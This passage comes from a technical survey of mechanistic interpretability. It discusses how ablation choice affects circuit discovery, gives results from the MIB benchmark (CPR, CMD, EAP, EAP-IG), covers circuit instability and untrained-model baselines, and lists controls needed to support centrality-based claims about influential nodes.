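Even when the true algorithm is known, which edges belong to the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling leaves this information intact because it is the same for every prompt, but zeroing destroys it. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zeroing but not under resampling. All three automatic search methods they tested found the circuit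 perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same ablation as the search.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

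*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods across seven groups of models. The performance drops under the two methods correlated at about 0.99 or higher in five groups, but at only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. The paper notes that average activations are close to zero in the models where the methods agree, but often not in GPT-2. This is awkward for the field because many of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2.

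The ranking of attribution methods can also change with the type of ablation. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that did well when ablation used values from contrasting prompts did much worse with zero ablation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own prompts and ablations, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardizes both. Its benchmark for locating circuits covers indirect-object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions from ARC. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model is tested on every task.

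A method ranks the edges, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It patches everything else with values from a fixed contrasting prompt. Faithfulness, $f$, is the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used, but with patched values instead of averages, so a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The benchmark reports two totals over the proportion $k$ of edges kept:

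$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalizes any departure from the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 therefore improves CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. CPR suits a search for helpful components, and CMD suits a search for all components that affect the answer, including those that work against it.

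The table gives CMD (lower is better) for some of the tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-IG uses integrated gradients between the original and contrasting prompts.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
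| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG performed best on average across the benchmark, though plain EAP beat it on some tasks. Information Flow Routes did worse than random edges in three of the 11 task-model combinations. This result is the most direct evidence here that a sensible graph built from a forward pass can rank edges badly by causal importance.

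The test favors methods that use the contrasting prompt, because the evaluation uses it too. When EAP estimated the effects of mean ablation instead, its distance on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to have a known circuit for the names task. On that model, Information Flow Routes and EAP-IG both identified the correct edges with an AUROC of 0.71. Information Flow Routes may therefore be better at finding parts of the computation than at isolating what separates one answer from another.

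Exact patching has no approximation error, so its score of 0.49 on Qwen is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since each edge needs its own test. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The either-or example has this problem, but it is hard to tell how much the problem affected the Qwen score.

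Later work improved the scores mainly by selecting edges more reliably. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which summarizes a competition on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), a method based on the geometry of answer tokens, scored comparably to EAP and EAP-IG.

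### Several circuits for one behavior

A circuit that scores highly on the benchmark isn't necessarily unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation of how they compute those functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

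Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large language model, but repeated searches often return different ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes this to edge scores that vary between prompts, averaging over a limited sample, and a cutoff that turns small differences in the averages into different graphs. If two edges have true scores of 0.50 and 0.49, a sampling error of 0.02 can determine which one passes the cutoff.

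These differences may not affect behavior much. *CircuitSteer* (2026) rebuilt circuits for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, from different samples. The circuits' edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in either circuit. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 73% of their edges. But the vectors computed from those circuits to steer the model were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

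Circuits can be informative even when they vary with the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices such as the ablation, the metric and the wording of the prompts. The discovered circuits changed a good deal, but they were more alike than random circuits of the same size. Their instability score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the random circuits.

Some instability reflects real differences in the computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so it searches for each template's circuit separately. It also proposes CEAP, a method that makes circuits more stable when the data are resampled, without making them less faithful.

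*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds, tested on 100 ImageNet classes. The random seed was therefore not a major source of variation, but a stable procedure can still return the same incomplete circuit every time, for instance by always keeping A1 and dropping A2.

### Untrained models

Some graph patterns come from the architecture or the text and would appear even in an untrained model, so a randomly initialized model is a natural control.

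*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features from trained and random transformers. Scores for how well an automatic description fits a feature did not separate the two. One likely reason is that an untrained transformer still carries the identity of its input tokens, so a feature can respond consistently to a word without taking part in any learned computation. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a node matters.

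This doesn't make the features of trained models meaningless. Birardi and Paulo's swaps often produced the specific new answer the researchers wanted, which a good label alone doesn't guarantee. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the autoencoders themselves do better than random baselines. One reason to doubt it comes from the other half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which tests how well methods locate a chosen concept inside a model. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than the plain entries of the model's vectors.

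Comparing a model with earlier stages of its training can also support a finding. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent reversal between adjacent layers in OLMo 7B after 5% of training. The reversal had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The equivalent test for a centrality score is to build the same graph for an untrained copy of the model on the same text. The causal mask, the number of layers below a node and the frequency of each token would stay the same. If "the" in a late layer still ranked near the top, its high rank in the trained model would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

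### Controls for centrality claims

To show that centrality identifies influential nodes, an experiment has to rule out simpler reasons for a large effect. At a minimum, it needs these controls:

- **Random nodes.** Removing an equal number of random nodes shows how much damage any removal does. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the top 1% of units lowered performance by 7.88%, but random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the control, most of the random damage would have looked like evidence for the ranking.
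- **Matched nodes.** Each high-ranked node needs a low-ranked partner in the same layer, with a similar activation size and a token that occurs about as often. The difference between their effects is what the ranking adds. GraphGhost's comparison of ranks 1–10 with ranks 11–20 lacks both this control and random nodes.
- **Simple baselines.** Ranking nodes by activation norm, token count, layer or attribution takes much less work than computing PageRank. If one of these predicts the effects equally well, the graph hasn't helped.
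- **Held-out prompts.** Researchers should fix the ranking, the number of nodes and the replacement values before testing on new prompts. Changing the wording as well shows whether the ranking depends on a template. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the names task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.
- **Joint and single removals.** Removing nodes one at a time misses substitutes, and removing them only as a group hides which ones matter.

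Joint removals quickly become too numerous to test in full, since twenty nodes have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a useful standard for methods that label some components unimportant. Ideally, removing any combination of those components should leave the output unchanged. The paper tests this on sampled combinations because checking all of them would take too long.

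A centrality study could do the same with its low-ranked nodes. In the either-or example, removing A1 or A2 alone would make both look unimportant, but a sample that happened to remove both would expose the mistake.
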